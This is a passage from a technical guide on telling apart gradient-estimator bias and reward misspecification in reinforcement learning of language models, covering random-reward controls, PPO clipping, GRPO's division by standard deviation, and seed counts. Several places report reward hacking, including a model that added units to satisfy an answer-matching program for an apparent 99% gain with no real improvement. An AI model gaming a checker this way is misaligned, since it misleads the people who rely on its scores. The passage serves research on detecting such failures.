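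One arm may also just learn faster. *SimHack* (2026) changed one training setting at a time, such as the learning rate or the number of sampled answers, and found that this made reward hacking begin earlier or later. After 500 updates, one arm might therefore have started hacking while the other is just about to. Comparing the arms at equal written reward avoids this.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes such a comparison in a simulated learning problem. Let p be the share of answers that an automatic checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q), and it falls while the reward rises if

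$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots mean rates of change. Two simulations started with the same p and q. In one, correctness soon began to fall, and in the other it kept rising. Only the features of the *rejected* answers differed, and these affect the direction of the update. The same flaw in a checker can thus be harmful or harmless depending on how learning proceeds, which is an interaction of the kind a two-by-two design can detect.

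Noise is easier to rule out. If the old estimator stops producing the unwanted behaviour when its batches are four times as large, noise was probably the cause.

Changing the estimator can unintentionally change exploration. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PPO's two clipping limits have opposite effects on the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its actions are. An engineer who changes the limits can add a third arm that keeps the old limits and uses an entropy bonus to match the new arm's entropy. If the unwanted behaviour disappears in both the new arm and the third arm, exploration explains the change.

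The two estimators may share a bias, in which case swapping them will not reveal it. PPO and GRPO, for instance, normally use the same clipping. A shared bias can be detected by saving a policy and comparing each estimator's update with a gradient computed from a very large sample. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) used about a million samples for this, compared with about 2,000 in an ordinary update. The reference gradient should come from a simple estimator known to be unbiased, with full sampled returns and no clipping, because otherwise it may contain the same error.

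The usual measure of agreement is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two updates in the same direction, 0 at a right angle and negative at wider angles. *Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control* (2024) points out that an unbiased but noisy estimator also scores low, so a low value for single updates does not prove bias. If the noise is ten times as long as the true gradient, a single unbiased estimate has a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Averaging 10,000 estimates before comparing cuts the noise to a tenth of the gradient's length and raises the similarity to about 0.995. If the averaged update still scores far below 1, the estimator is biased.

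Even a confirmed bias might not explain the behaviour. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) compared gradients with reference gradients estimated from ten million samples and found that, on a simulated arm called Reacher, the settings that performed better had less accurate gradients. This comparison can detect an error at one saved policy, but retraining is needed to show the error's effect.

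### Tuning both arms

If engineers have spent months tuning the old estimator, the new one may perform worse only because its settings are wrong. Engstrom and colleagues addressed a similar problem in comparing PPO with TRPO by training both with and without the extra details in PPO's code. Each average return below comes from at least 80 trained agents.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
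|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison was between PPO with the extras and TRPO without them. On Humanoid, PPO leads by 220 points in that comparison, but TRPO leads by 224 when both have the extras.

Engstrom and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the choice of algorithm does not seem to matter significantly once the extras are the same. In their data, the 95% intervals for PPO and TRPO with the extras do not overlap on either Walker2d or Humanoid. But they searched over more settings for TRPO with the extras than for PPO, so better tuning may explain part of TRPO's lead on Humanoid. A fair test gives both algorithms the same search budget, chooses the settings by written return rather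 than by the behaviour under study, and reruns the chosen settings with new seeds.

Advice on training language models also conflicts. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training tricks, notes that GRPO normalises rewards within each group of answers, while REINFORCE++ normalises them across the whole batch. In its experiments, group normalisation worked well in every reward setting, but batch normalisation was more stable when rewards were large. Swapping the estimator may therefore give different results at different reward scales.

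### A better optimiser and a hidden flaw

A better estimator can make behaviour worse when the reward is misspecified, because it optimises that reward more effectively. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports a case in which more training had this effect. When a language model got every answer to a problem wrong, a judge model rewarded it for setting the problem up well. At a twelfth of the full training scale, little changed. At full scale, the model learned to add the units that the answer-matching program required, which produced an apparent gain of 99% but no real improvement. The paper states that the experiment was never rerun with a valid scorer, so this is a single incident rather than a measured trend.

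An engineer who had changed the estimator between those two runs could easily have blamed the new estimator, and going back to the old one would have seemed to fix the problem. Running the true-reward control with the *stronger* optimiser guards against this mistake. If the bad behaviour disappears under the true reward while the agent still learns the task, the written reward had a flaw that the weaker optimiser did not exploit.

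### How many training runs

Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings and different random seeds. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), although the groups differed only in their seeds. According to Colas and colleagues, all the papers Henderson and colleagues had reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

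The rule given earlier for evaluation episodes, n ≈ 16σ²/δ², also works for training runs if σ is the standard deviation *between runs*. If σ is 5 percentage points, each arm needs 16 runs to detect a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 100 for 2. An interaction combines four averages instead of two, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes twice as many runs in each cell.

σ varies widely between language-model experiments. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code with three seeds and measured a standard deviation of about 0.5 points or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. When σ is 1 point, four runs per arm can detect a difference of 2 points. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found that three nearly identical RLOO runs agreed to within about 2 points, with most of the variation coming from the evaluation.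 By contrast, *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) calculated that telling two of its more variable settings apart would take about 46 runs of each.

*Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times for accuracy and three times for faithful reasoning, and measured how much the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. The accuracy runs scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. Each run's result was statistically significant by its own internal checks, yet the accuracy runs differed in sign. Those checks measure the uncertainty about one trained model, not about the training method, so a significant result from a single run can be misleading about the method.

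Engineers should therefore run the old arm several times before trying anything new. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats these repeated runs as the control condition because they show how much results vary when the recipe stays the same. In that project, the variation between runs was about twice the error bar that researchers usually quote. The evaluation also has to be large enough. *What Broke & Why* mentions a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the evaluation grew to 500.

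Giving both arms the same seed may not remove much noise. *Teach it to stop* crossed three draws of training data with eight seeds and found that the seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. Most of the variance came from the data draw and from unexplained differences between runs, so sharing the data matters more. In one setting the results fell into two clusters, and the second appeared only with the tenth seed. An average would describe neither cluster, which is a good reason to show every run.

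Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs, but reliable comparisons of median scores needed 50 to 100. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting intervals and using the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and varies less when there are few runs. The interquartile mean suits comparisons of typical performance but is a poor summary of rare failures, because the failed runs may all be in the lowest quarter of scores, which it discards.

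### When the behaviour does not change

Finding no difference after swapping the estimator is informative only if the experiment could have detected a difference. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the lack of a statistically significant result does not show that there is no effect.

The engineer should first confirm that the swap took effect by checking that the two estimators' averaged updates differ at the same saved policy. As a positive control, the engineer can also add a known bias, which should produce the behaviour that theory predicts. If it does not, the experiment is too insensitive to rule out estimator bias.

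Suppose the derivation predicted that removing the suspected term would reduce unwanted behaviour by 25 points, but the measured reduction is 2 points, with a 95% interval from −6 to 10. The interval excludes the predicted effect, so the term is not the main cause of the behaviour for this starting model and reward. A reduction of 8 points is still compatible with the data, and the effect could differ in a longer run or with a smaller network.

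If the unwanted behaviour persists after the estimator is swapped, that does not show that the reward is at fault. Both versions of the algorithm may share another bias, or the reward and the original estimator may each be enough to cause the behaviour. Attributing the behaviour to the reward requires separate evidence, such as finding that the unwanted behaviour scores at least as high as the intended one, or that an agent trained on the true reward learns the task and no longer shows the behaviour.

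## Training on random rewards to see what the algorithm does by itself

Swapping estimators may not reveal a bias that both share. A *random-reward control* tests an algorithm without comparing it to another. The engineer replaces the written reward with a coin flip, so every answer has the same chance of earning a point, and then trains as usual.

With random rewards, every policy has the same expected return, so the true gradient is zero. An unbiased gradient estimator still changes the policy, because some answers in each batch get higher rewards by chance, but these updates average to zero. If runs with different seeds all change in the same way, the cause must be the update rule, the starting model, the data or the prompt rather than the reward.

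### Gains from a coin flip

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this control on language models. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on five different rewards separately. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | Answers that earn 1 point | Gain in percentage points |
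|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Answers matching the starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Answers matching a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Each answer with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer that puts something in a box | 13.8 |

Training on random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from training on correct ones. Changing the probability of a reward to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 still led to gains of 15 to 20 points. At a probability of 0, training changed nothing because every answer got the same score.

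The effect depended heavily on the model. Among the ten models Shao and colleagues tried, Qwen models often improved with wrong or uninformative rewards, while Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse. The gains were also smaller on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems were written after the models' training data ended. Rewards other than ground truth changed scores on it by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

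Shao and colleagues trace much of the improvement to a behavior they call *code reasoning*. Before the random-reward training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with Python were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. Training on random rewards raised the share with Python to 95.6%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for nearly half of the gain. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" before the random-reward training raised its score by 15 points.

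Python use spread in the random-reward run even though no program was checking the answers. So we don't need to assume that the checking program favoured code to explain why Python also spread under the format reward.

### How clipping could favour likely answers

When rewards are random, the average advantage of every kind of answer in GRPO is zero. Most answers contain code, so code answers get most of the rewards. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which penalises answers that get 0, and code answers get most of these penalties too. Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not change the zero average. The larger share of rewards therefore does not explain why training would favour code.

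Shao and colleagues suspect PPO's clipping, which GRPO keeps. Clipping matters only when the algorithm makes several updates from one batch of answers, because on the first update the policy has not moved yet. Later, a token's ratio ρ may be outside the limits, where clipping cancels only the pushes that would take it further out. With random rewards, which are positive and negative equally often, the average push on a token is proportional to

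$$\mathbb{E}[\text{push}] \propto \begin{cases} -\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|A| & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ +\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|A| & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

With ε = 0.2 and an old probability of 0.05, a token's clipping limits are 0.04 and 0.06. If random rewards happen to raise its probability to 0.07, clipping blocks further increases but still allows decreases. If they happen to lower it to 0.03, clipping allows only increases, so in both cases it pushes the probability back towards 0.05.

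The slides for *Spurious Rewards* (2025) give the example of a token with an old probability of 0.85. Its upper clipping limit is 1.02, which is above any possible probability. A chance rise to 0.95 therefore stays within the limits, but a chance fall to 0.65 goes below the lower limit of 0.68, where updates can only raise the probability. Over many batches, tokens that were already likely become more likely. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, those tokens often lead to code, which leads to correct answers.

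Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the training code, and in two other setups they gave each set of answers only one update, either by enlarging the update batches or by sampling fewer answers at a time. None gave a robust gain, and code reasoning no longer rose steadily. But unclipped runs were very unstable, and some seeds still reached high accuracy by chance.

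In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues made clipping their main explanation for the gains from training on random rewards and concluded that these gains do not reflect real improvements in capability.

### Conflicting evidence on clipping

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to compare four algorithms on the same Qwen model. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true policy gradient more closely, kept performance flat under random rewards and improved it under correct ones. PPO and GRPO changed performance considerably under random rewards, but GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues attribute these changes to shortcuts such as clipping and normalisation and, according to Chen and colleagues, also to artefacts of the evaluation.

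Oertell and colleagues found the same kind of bias in a problem with no language model. The agent chose between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted towards whichever option the agent was more likely to choose at the start, while the basic policy gradient did not. This supports the idea that the algorithm amplifies existing preferences. It is less clear whether this bias also explains the benchmark gains, because a steady bias towards code should not lower the score on some seeds.

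Chen and colleagues reject clipping as the explanation for the gains. In their runs, clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. They calculate that, with settings like those of Shao and colleagues, the unclipped part of the training signal is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction made by the upper clipping limit.

The smaller part could still matter over a whole training run. Under random rewards, the larger part is noise that averages to zero, while the smaller part may always point the same way. If the noise is independent from one update to the next, its total grows with the square root of the number of updates, while a constant bias adds up in proportion to the number of updates. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise would equal the accumulated noise after 17², or 289, updates, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300.

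Chen and colleagues' experiments are harder to dismiss. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeatedly with and without clipping, and found that accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. This contradicts Shao and colleagues' average result, although both teams' unclipped runs varied widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty answer checkers, considers the question open because the experiments used different prompts, clipping and models.

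Chen and colleagues do find a consistent effect of clipping on the policy's entropy, which fell steadily in the clipped runs and rose in the unclipped ones. For a policy that chooses between two actions with probabilities β and 1 − β, they show that one unclipped update with random rewards changes the entropy H by about

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H] \approx -c\,\eta^2\left[1+(1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right]$$

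where η is the step size and c is a positive constant. The bracket is positive when β is between 0.176 and 0.824, so a fairly balanced policy becomes less varied. A more lopsided policy becomes more varied. Updates that average to zero can therefore still change entropy in a predictable direction, because entropy is a curved function of the policy. A small but consistent change under random rewards does not by itself prove that the gradient estimate is biased.

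Lower entropy helps only if the policy already favours correct answers. When Chen and colleagues trained models on harder problems from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Two stronger models, QwQ-32B and a version of Llama trained on a reasoning model's outputs, did improve.

To explain why strong models benefit more, Chen and colleagues calculate how much credit random rewards take away from correct answers. If n of a group of G answers are correct, the expected loss and its variance are

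$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

With 16 answers, the expected loss falls from 4 when 8 are correct to 1.75 when 14 are. The variance shrinks too, which is consistent with the smoother training of strong models. But the expected loss, n(G − n)/G, equals the total credit that a perfect checker would have given the correct answers. On average, random rewards therefore neither reinforce nor discourage correct answers, however strong the model is. The calculation explains why strong models are more stable but not why their average score should go up.

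### Memorised problems and the starting model

The model may also have already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to complete it. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems and Llama3.1-8B only 3.8%. On a benchmark the models had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random rewards may therefore have helped Qwen recall answers rather than work them out.

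*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for this recall inside the model. It identifies groups of layers that seem to retrieve memorised answers, and reports that strengthening or weakening parts of this circuit raises or lowers performance on contaminated problems. Its tests count a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include any problem the model newly solved by writing code, so the tests can't fully separate recall from code-writing.

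Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't fully explain the gains, because their distilled Llama model also improved and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated, did not improve as much. The Llama result is weaker evidence than it seems, because they also report that both the model it was built from and the model it was distilled from show contamination on MATH-500.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, generated their own arithmetic problems to avoid leaked ones. They took two saved versions of the OLMo-2 7B model, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more carefully chosen data. They recorded answers from each version, assigned the answers random rewards, and trained both versions on the same answers and rewards, with 16 runs per combination.

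| Source of the answers | Mean gain of the earlier version | Mean gain of the later version | Best final score of the later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

Both versions learned from the same answers, so the quality of the answers can't explain the difference between the two columns of gains. Something about the starting model must matter. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later version had abilities it was not yet using reliably, and that even random training could bring them out.

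One run accounts for about 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average gain in the first row. It rose from the later version's starting score of 13.5% to 80%, a gain of 66.5 points, while the other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. The 13.7-point gain depends much less on one run.

The prompt also matters. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens, so there was nothing to solve. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction, no run scored above 23%.

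Prompts can produce large gains without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4%. This suggests the usual starting score understates what the model can do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results. They argue that training should at least beat careful prompting.

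### Good behaviour from wrong rewards in offline learning

A similar effect occurs in offline reinforcement learning. Li, Misra and Kolobov (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that on many standard datasets, agents learned to perform well and safely even when every reward was zero or had its sign reversed.

Li and colleagues attribute this result to two features of offline training. Pessimistic algorithms, such as conservative Q-learning, give the agent an incentive to stay where there is data, which they call a *survival instinct*. The data is also often biased towards sensible behaviour, so an agent that stays within it behaves sensibly.

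Suppose a log records only robots driving safely along a road, and a pessimistic agent values leaving the road at −100. The true reward is 0.1 points per step, which is worth 10 over a long drive at a discount factor of 0.99. Driving is worth −10 if an engineer accidentally reverses the sign, and 0 if every reward is zero. The agent stays on the road in all three cases because each value is higher than −100.

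An engineer who has only seen the robot drive well might conclude that the reversed reward is sound. The mistake would appear when the same reward was used with an online algorithm, because the agent could try parking and get a return of 0 instead of −10. Comparing the returns for driving and parking under the written reward would reveal the problem earlier.

With both language models and offline agents, then, an improvement can be wrongly credited to the reward. If a new reward raises a Qwen model's score by 20 points, that may be little evidence that the reward is good, since rewards assigned by coin flip did the same. *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends including random or otherwise spurious rewards as a standard control and testing on several model families.

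### How to run the control

The random rewards should resemble the real ones but carry no information about the answers. For a language model, one way to do this is to compute the real rewards and shuffle them among the answers to the same prompt, which preserves how many answers earn a point and how much the rewards vary. A further run with a constant reward shows the effect of the loss terms that don't depend on the reward. Plain GRPO should leave the model unchanged in that run, so any change must come from something like a KL penalty, an entropy bonus or a bug.

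Several seeds are essential because random rewards make training wander. The starting score is already known, so the control needs only half as many runs as each arm of an estimator swap:

$$n \approx 8\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If σ is 10 points and the average change worth detecting, δ, is 5, that means 32 runs.

If the scores or the unwanted behaviour change consistently, the next step is to repeat the random-reward runs with clipping on and off. The cleanest comparison is to switch clipping off in the code, because changing the batch size instead also changes the number of updates or the noise in each one. But unclipped training can break down. In one run by Chen and colleagues, the distilled Llama model's score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply when its gradients exploded around step 150. Recording gradient sizes helps to distinguish such a collapse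 from a bias. An RLOO run without clipping provides another comparison.

The test problems should be new, either generated for the experiment or written after the model's training cutoff. Testing a second model family and several prompts shows how far the result depends on the starting model. If the change disappears when a different model is trained with the same algorithm, the estimator alone is not enough to cause it, though it may still be amplifying a habit that only the first model has.

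Subtracting the gain under random rewards from the gain under correct rewards does not give the reward's contribution, because the two kinds of reward can change the model in different ways. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, the gains differ by only 7.7 points, but code reasoning kept increasing under random rewards, while under correct rewards it rose quickly and then declined as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language.

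Real rewards can also be partly random. Lambert, who worked on the clipping explanation with Shao, warns in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that a buggy answer checker may push a model towards whatever bias the training program has. Both the reward and the algorithm would then be at fault, and an engineer could use the random-reward control to see what the algorithm does when the checker provides no useful information.

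Finding no bias with random rewards does not prove that the estimator is sound, because some biases appear only when actions have different average rewards. In Nota and Thomas's counterexample, the faulty update multiplies each state's weight by the difference in value between the two actions. With random rewards, that difference averages zero in every state, so the wrong weights have no effect on the average update. The control would therefore miss this bias, even though the algorithm learns the worst possible policy from the real reward.

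## Dividing by the group's standard deviation: overconfident predictions and inflated side rewards

Training on random rewards also doesn't reveal the bias that GRPO introduces by dividing by the standard deviation. This bias appears when the reward is informative and the outcome depends partly on chance. The best evidence for it comes from swapping the estimator used to train models to predict probabilities.

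### Two experiments on predicting probabilities

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The training data contain only the outcome of each case. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome. A prediction of 70% earns log 0.7, or −0.36, if the answer is yes, and log 0.3, or −1.20, if it is no. This reward is a *proper scoring rule*, so its average is highest when the model predicts the true probability.

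The intended behaviour is *calibration*, meaning that events the model gives a 70% chance should happen 70% of the time. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency across bins of predictions, so 0 is perfect.

The first experiment used synthetic data with known probabilities. Each of 10,000 questions belonged to one of 20 categories, and each category had its own randomly chosen rate of yes answers. The "language model" was a small table that learned, for each category, how often to output each of 99 tokens from 0.01 to 0.99.

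The second used Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, and data from laboratory experiments that suppress one gene at a time with the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Each prompt named a gene and described a property of the cell by listing 15 marker genes. The model had to give the chance, from 1% to 99%, that suppressing the gene would strongly affect that property.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, synthetic | Accuracy, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
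|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly differed because it depends only on whether each prediction is on the correct side of 50%. An engineer tracking only accuracy would have missed the problem.

On the synthetic data, GRPO drove the prediction to 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and to 0.01 for every category below it. The model's confidence was therefore 99% in each of these categories, but the outcome it favored occurred 75.1% of the time. The difference of 0.239 equals the calibration error in the table, so the model was as overconfident as its tokens allowed.

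Clipping did not change GRPO's error, which was 0.239 with one update per batch, when clipping has no effect, and with ten updates per batch at clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.001. The other algorithms' errors stayed at or below 0.008 in all three settings. In the CRISPR experiment, every version used clipping and left out GRPO's separate division by answer length.

The CRISPR comparison seems to rest on one training run per algorithm. It also tested GRPO at the point where the other three had their best validation reward, although GRPO's own validation reward had begun to fall much earlier. An earlier GRPO checkpoint might have been less overconfident. The falling reward is still evidence that the model wasn't gaming its reward, because gaming would have raised it.

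### How the division makes 0.9 beat the true probability

Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and half the predictions in a group are 0.7 and half are 0.9. All the predictions are scored against the same outcome, so there are only two cases.

| Outcome | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Advantage of 0.7 after division | Advantage of 0.9 after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (70% of the time) | −0.357 | −0.105 | −1 | +1 |
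| No (30% of the time) | −1.204 | −2.303 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | −0.611 | −0.765 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The raw rewards favour 0.7 by about 0.154 on average, because predicting 0.9 gains a little when the answer is yes and loses a lot when it is no. But the standard deviation is also small when the answer is yes (0.126) and large when it is no (0.549), so after the division both gaps equal 2. A loss now counts only as much as a gain, and gains are more frequent, so the divided rewards favour 0.9 by 0.8 on average. In a group split between 0.9 and 0.99, the same arithmetic favours 0.99 by 0.8.

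Scoring the intended behaviour shows that the reward is sound. Always predicting 0.7 earns −0.611 on average, compared with −1.389 for 0.99. Since the reward is a proper scoring rule, no other prediction can earn more than 0.7 does on average. An observer who saw only the overconfident predictions might conclude that the reward favours overconfidence.

Bereket and Leskovec give an approximate formula for the average advantage that GRPO assigns to a prediction p̂ when the true probability is p:

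$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A(\hat p)] \approx \frac{p\,\big(r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1\big)}{\sigma_1+\epsilon} + \frac{(1-p)\,\big(r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0\big)}{\sigma_0+\epsilon}$$

Here r(p̂, 1) and r(p̂, 0) are the rewards if the answer is yes or no, μ and σ are the group's mean reward and standard deviation in each case, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without the two denominators, the formula would give the true advantage. It assumes large groups and ignores the link between a group's mean and its standard deviation.

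If the predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two denominators are equal and the division does no harm. Once the predictions concentrate above one half, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, which weakens the penalty for overconfidence. The predictions then move higher, which weakens the penalty further.

This feedback has a simple form when the predictions cluster closely around some value m. The formula then gives the same direction as an unbiased update would if the true probability were p*, where

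$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m}{1-m}$$

A calibrated model does not stay calibrated. If p and m are both 0.7, p* is 0.84. Once the predictions rise to 0.84, p* is 0.93, and once they reach 0.93, it is 0.97.

Using another proper scoring rule would not help. The *Brier score*, which penalises the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, gives the same equation for p*. Bereket and Leskovec calculated GRPO's advantages under the Brier score and found a similar pattern.

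### Forecasts with more than two outcomes

The distortion need not always be overconfidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a language model to search the news and forecast real events, many of which had more than two possible outcomes. They prove that if outcome k has probability q_k, GRPO's update in a large group aims for a different set of probabilities:

$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j q_j/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)}$$

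where σ_k is the standard deviation of the reward when k happens. The two sets agree only if every outcome has the same standard deviation.

Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the reward's standard deviation is twice as large when the first one happens. The update then pushes the forecast toward about 43%, 43% and 14%, which is underconfident. It always pushes toward sharper forecasts if the more likely outcomes have the smaller standard deviations. So an underconfident model doesn't prove that the division is harmless.

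The result describes one moment in training, because the standard deviations change with the policy. It also assumes that all the forecasts in a group use the same evidence, but the real model could run a different search for each forecast.

Ye and colleagues tested dividing by the group's standard deviation on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, keeping the data, starting model and optimiser fixed. The errors below are Brier scores summed over the possible outcomes. The untrained model's error was 0.731.

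| Training reward | Error with the division | Error without it | Unusable forecasts, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 and 3 of 3,188 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 and 13 of 3,188 |

In both cases, the model trained with the division was overconfident, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the model trained without it. The division also lowered the written reward, so this is a learning failure.

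The first row overstates the effect on calibration because each unusable forecast counts as the worst possible error, 2. The 121 unusable forecasts account for roughly half of the gap. In the second row, which does not have this problem, the model's error was larger after training than before.

The log reward also had a slight flaw. To keep it finite, Ye and colleagues treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, so for an outcome rarer than that, predicting zero scores slightly better than predicting the true probability. The advantage is less than 0.001 points, far too small to explain the results.

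### Right-or-wrong rewards as another explanation

Language models often become overconfident after reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) attributes this to the usual right-or-wrong reward, which scores a lucky guess the same as a well-founded answer and an admission of ignorance the same as a mistake.

Their alternative asks the model for an answer and a confidence q, and subtracts a Brier penalty:

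$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. The best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be correct and to state its true chance.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several passages, after removing some of the passages. With the right-or-wrong reward, the model was 63.0% accurate and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it always reported complete certainty. With the new reward, it was 62.1% accurate and had an error of 0.03. On six other datasets, the average error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.21 after training with the new one.

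Scoring the intended behaviour partly supports their explanation. If a model has a 20% chance of being correct, guessing earns 0.2 on average and saying "I don't know" earns 0, so the reward favours guessing. But "I'm 60% sure" and "I'm certain" earn the same if the answer is the same. This tie counts as misspecification, but with an unbiased estimator it does not directly push the model towards certainty. In the right-or-wrong runs, the model stated its confidence only when tested, not during training, so its overconfidence must have been there already or have arisen as a side effect of learning to answer.

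The estimator in these experiments was a modified GRPO without a KL penalty. Damani and colleagues compared rewards, not estimators, so their results show that a better reward can fix calibration, but not whether the estimator contributed to the problem.

A version of GRPO that kept the division could still have produced the error of 0.03. In Bereket and Leskovec's tasks, every prediction in a group is scored against the same outcome. Here a group can contain both right and wrong answers, and the same standard deviation applies to both, so the division doesn't shrink the penalty for wrong answers relative to the reward for right ones. The distortion would occur only in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong.

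An experimenter could separate the two explanations by training the same model on the same dataset four times, using each reward with and without the division, and asking for a stated confidence each time. Existing results suggest what to expect in some of these four cases.

| Reward | GRPO with the division | GRPO without it |
|---|---|---|
| Proper scoring rule | Overconfident in the experiments of Bereket and Leskovec and of Ye and colleagues | Calibrated in those of Bereket and Leskovec |
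| Right or wrong | Overconfident on either explanation | Overconfident only if the reward is enough by itself |

The bottom-right version is decisive. If training makes that model overconfident, removing the division will not protect models trained on right-or-wrong rewards. If it stays calibrated while the bottom-left version becomes overconfident, the division is necessary for the problem. The experimenter should run all four versions with several seeds, repeating the top row because the earlier results come from different tasks.

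### How a tiny bonus can outweigh correctness

The division can also make a minor part of the reward far too influential. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a short answer earns a bonus of 0.01. A model writes four answers to a hard problem, and all are wrong but two are short. The rewards are 0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.005, so the short answers get an advantage of +1 and the long ones get −1.

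If two of four equally long answers had been correct, those two would also have got +1 and the others −1. So being short gets as strong a push among wrong answers as being correct does among equally long ones. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.005 for being short and 0.5 for being correct.

For this one problem, the direction of the update is right, because a short wrong answer does earn slightly more than a long one. The trouble comes when the model learns a general habit of writing short answers. Suppose half the problems are too hard for it, and on the other half short answers cut its success rate from 50% to 45%. Long answers then earn 0.25 on average and short ones 0.235, so the reward favours long answers. If half the answers are short, the difference in advantage between short and long works out as follows:

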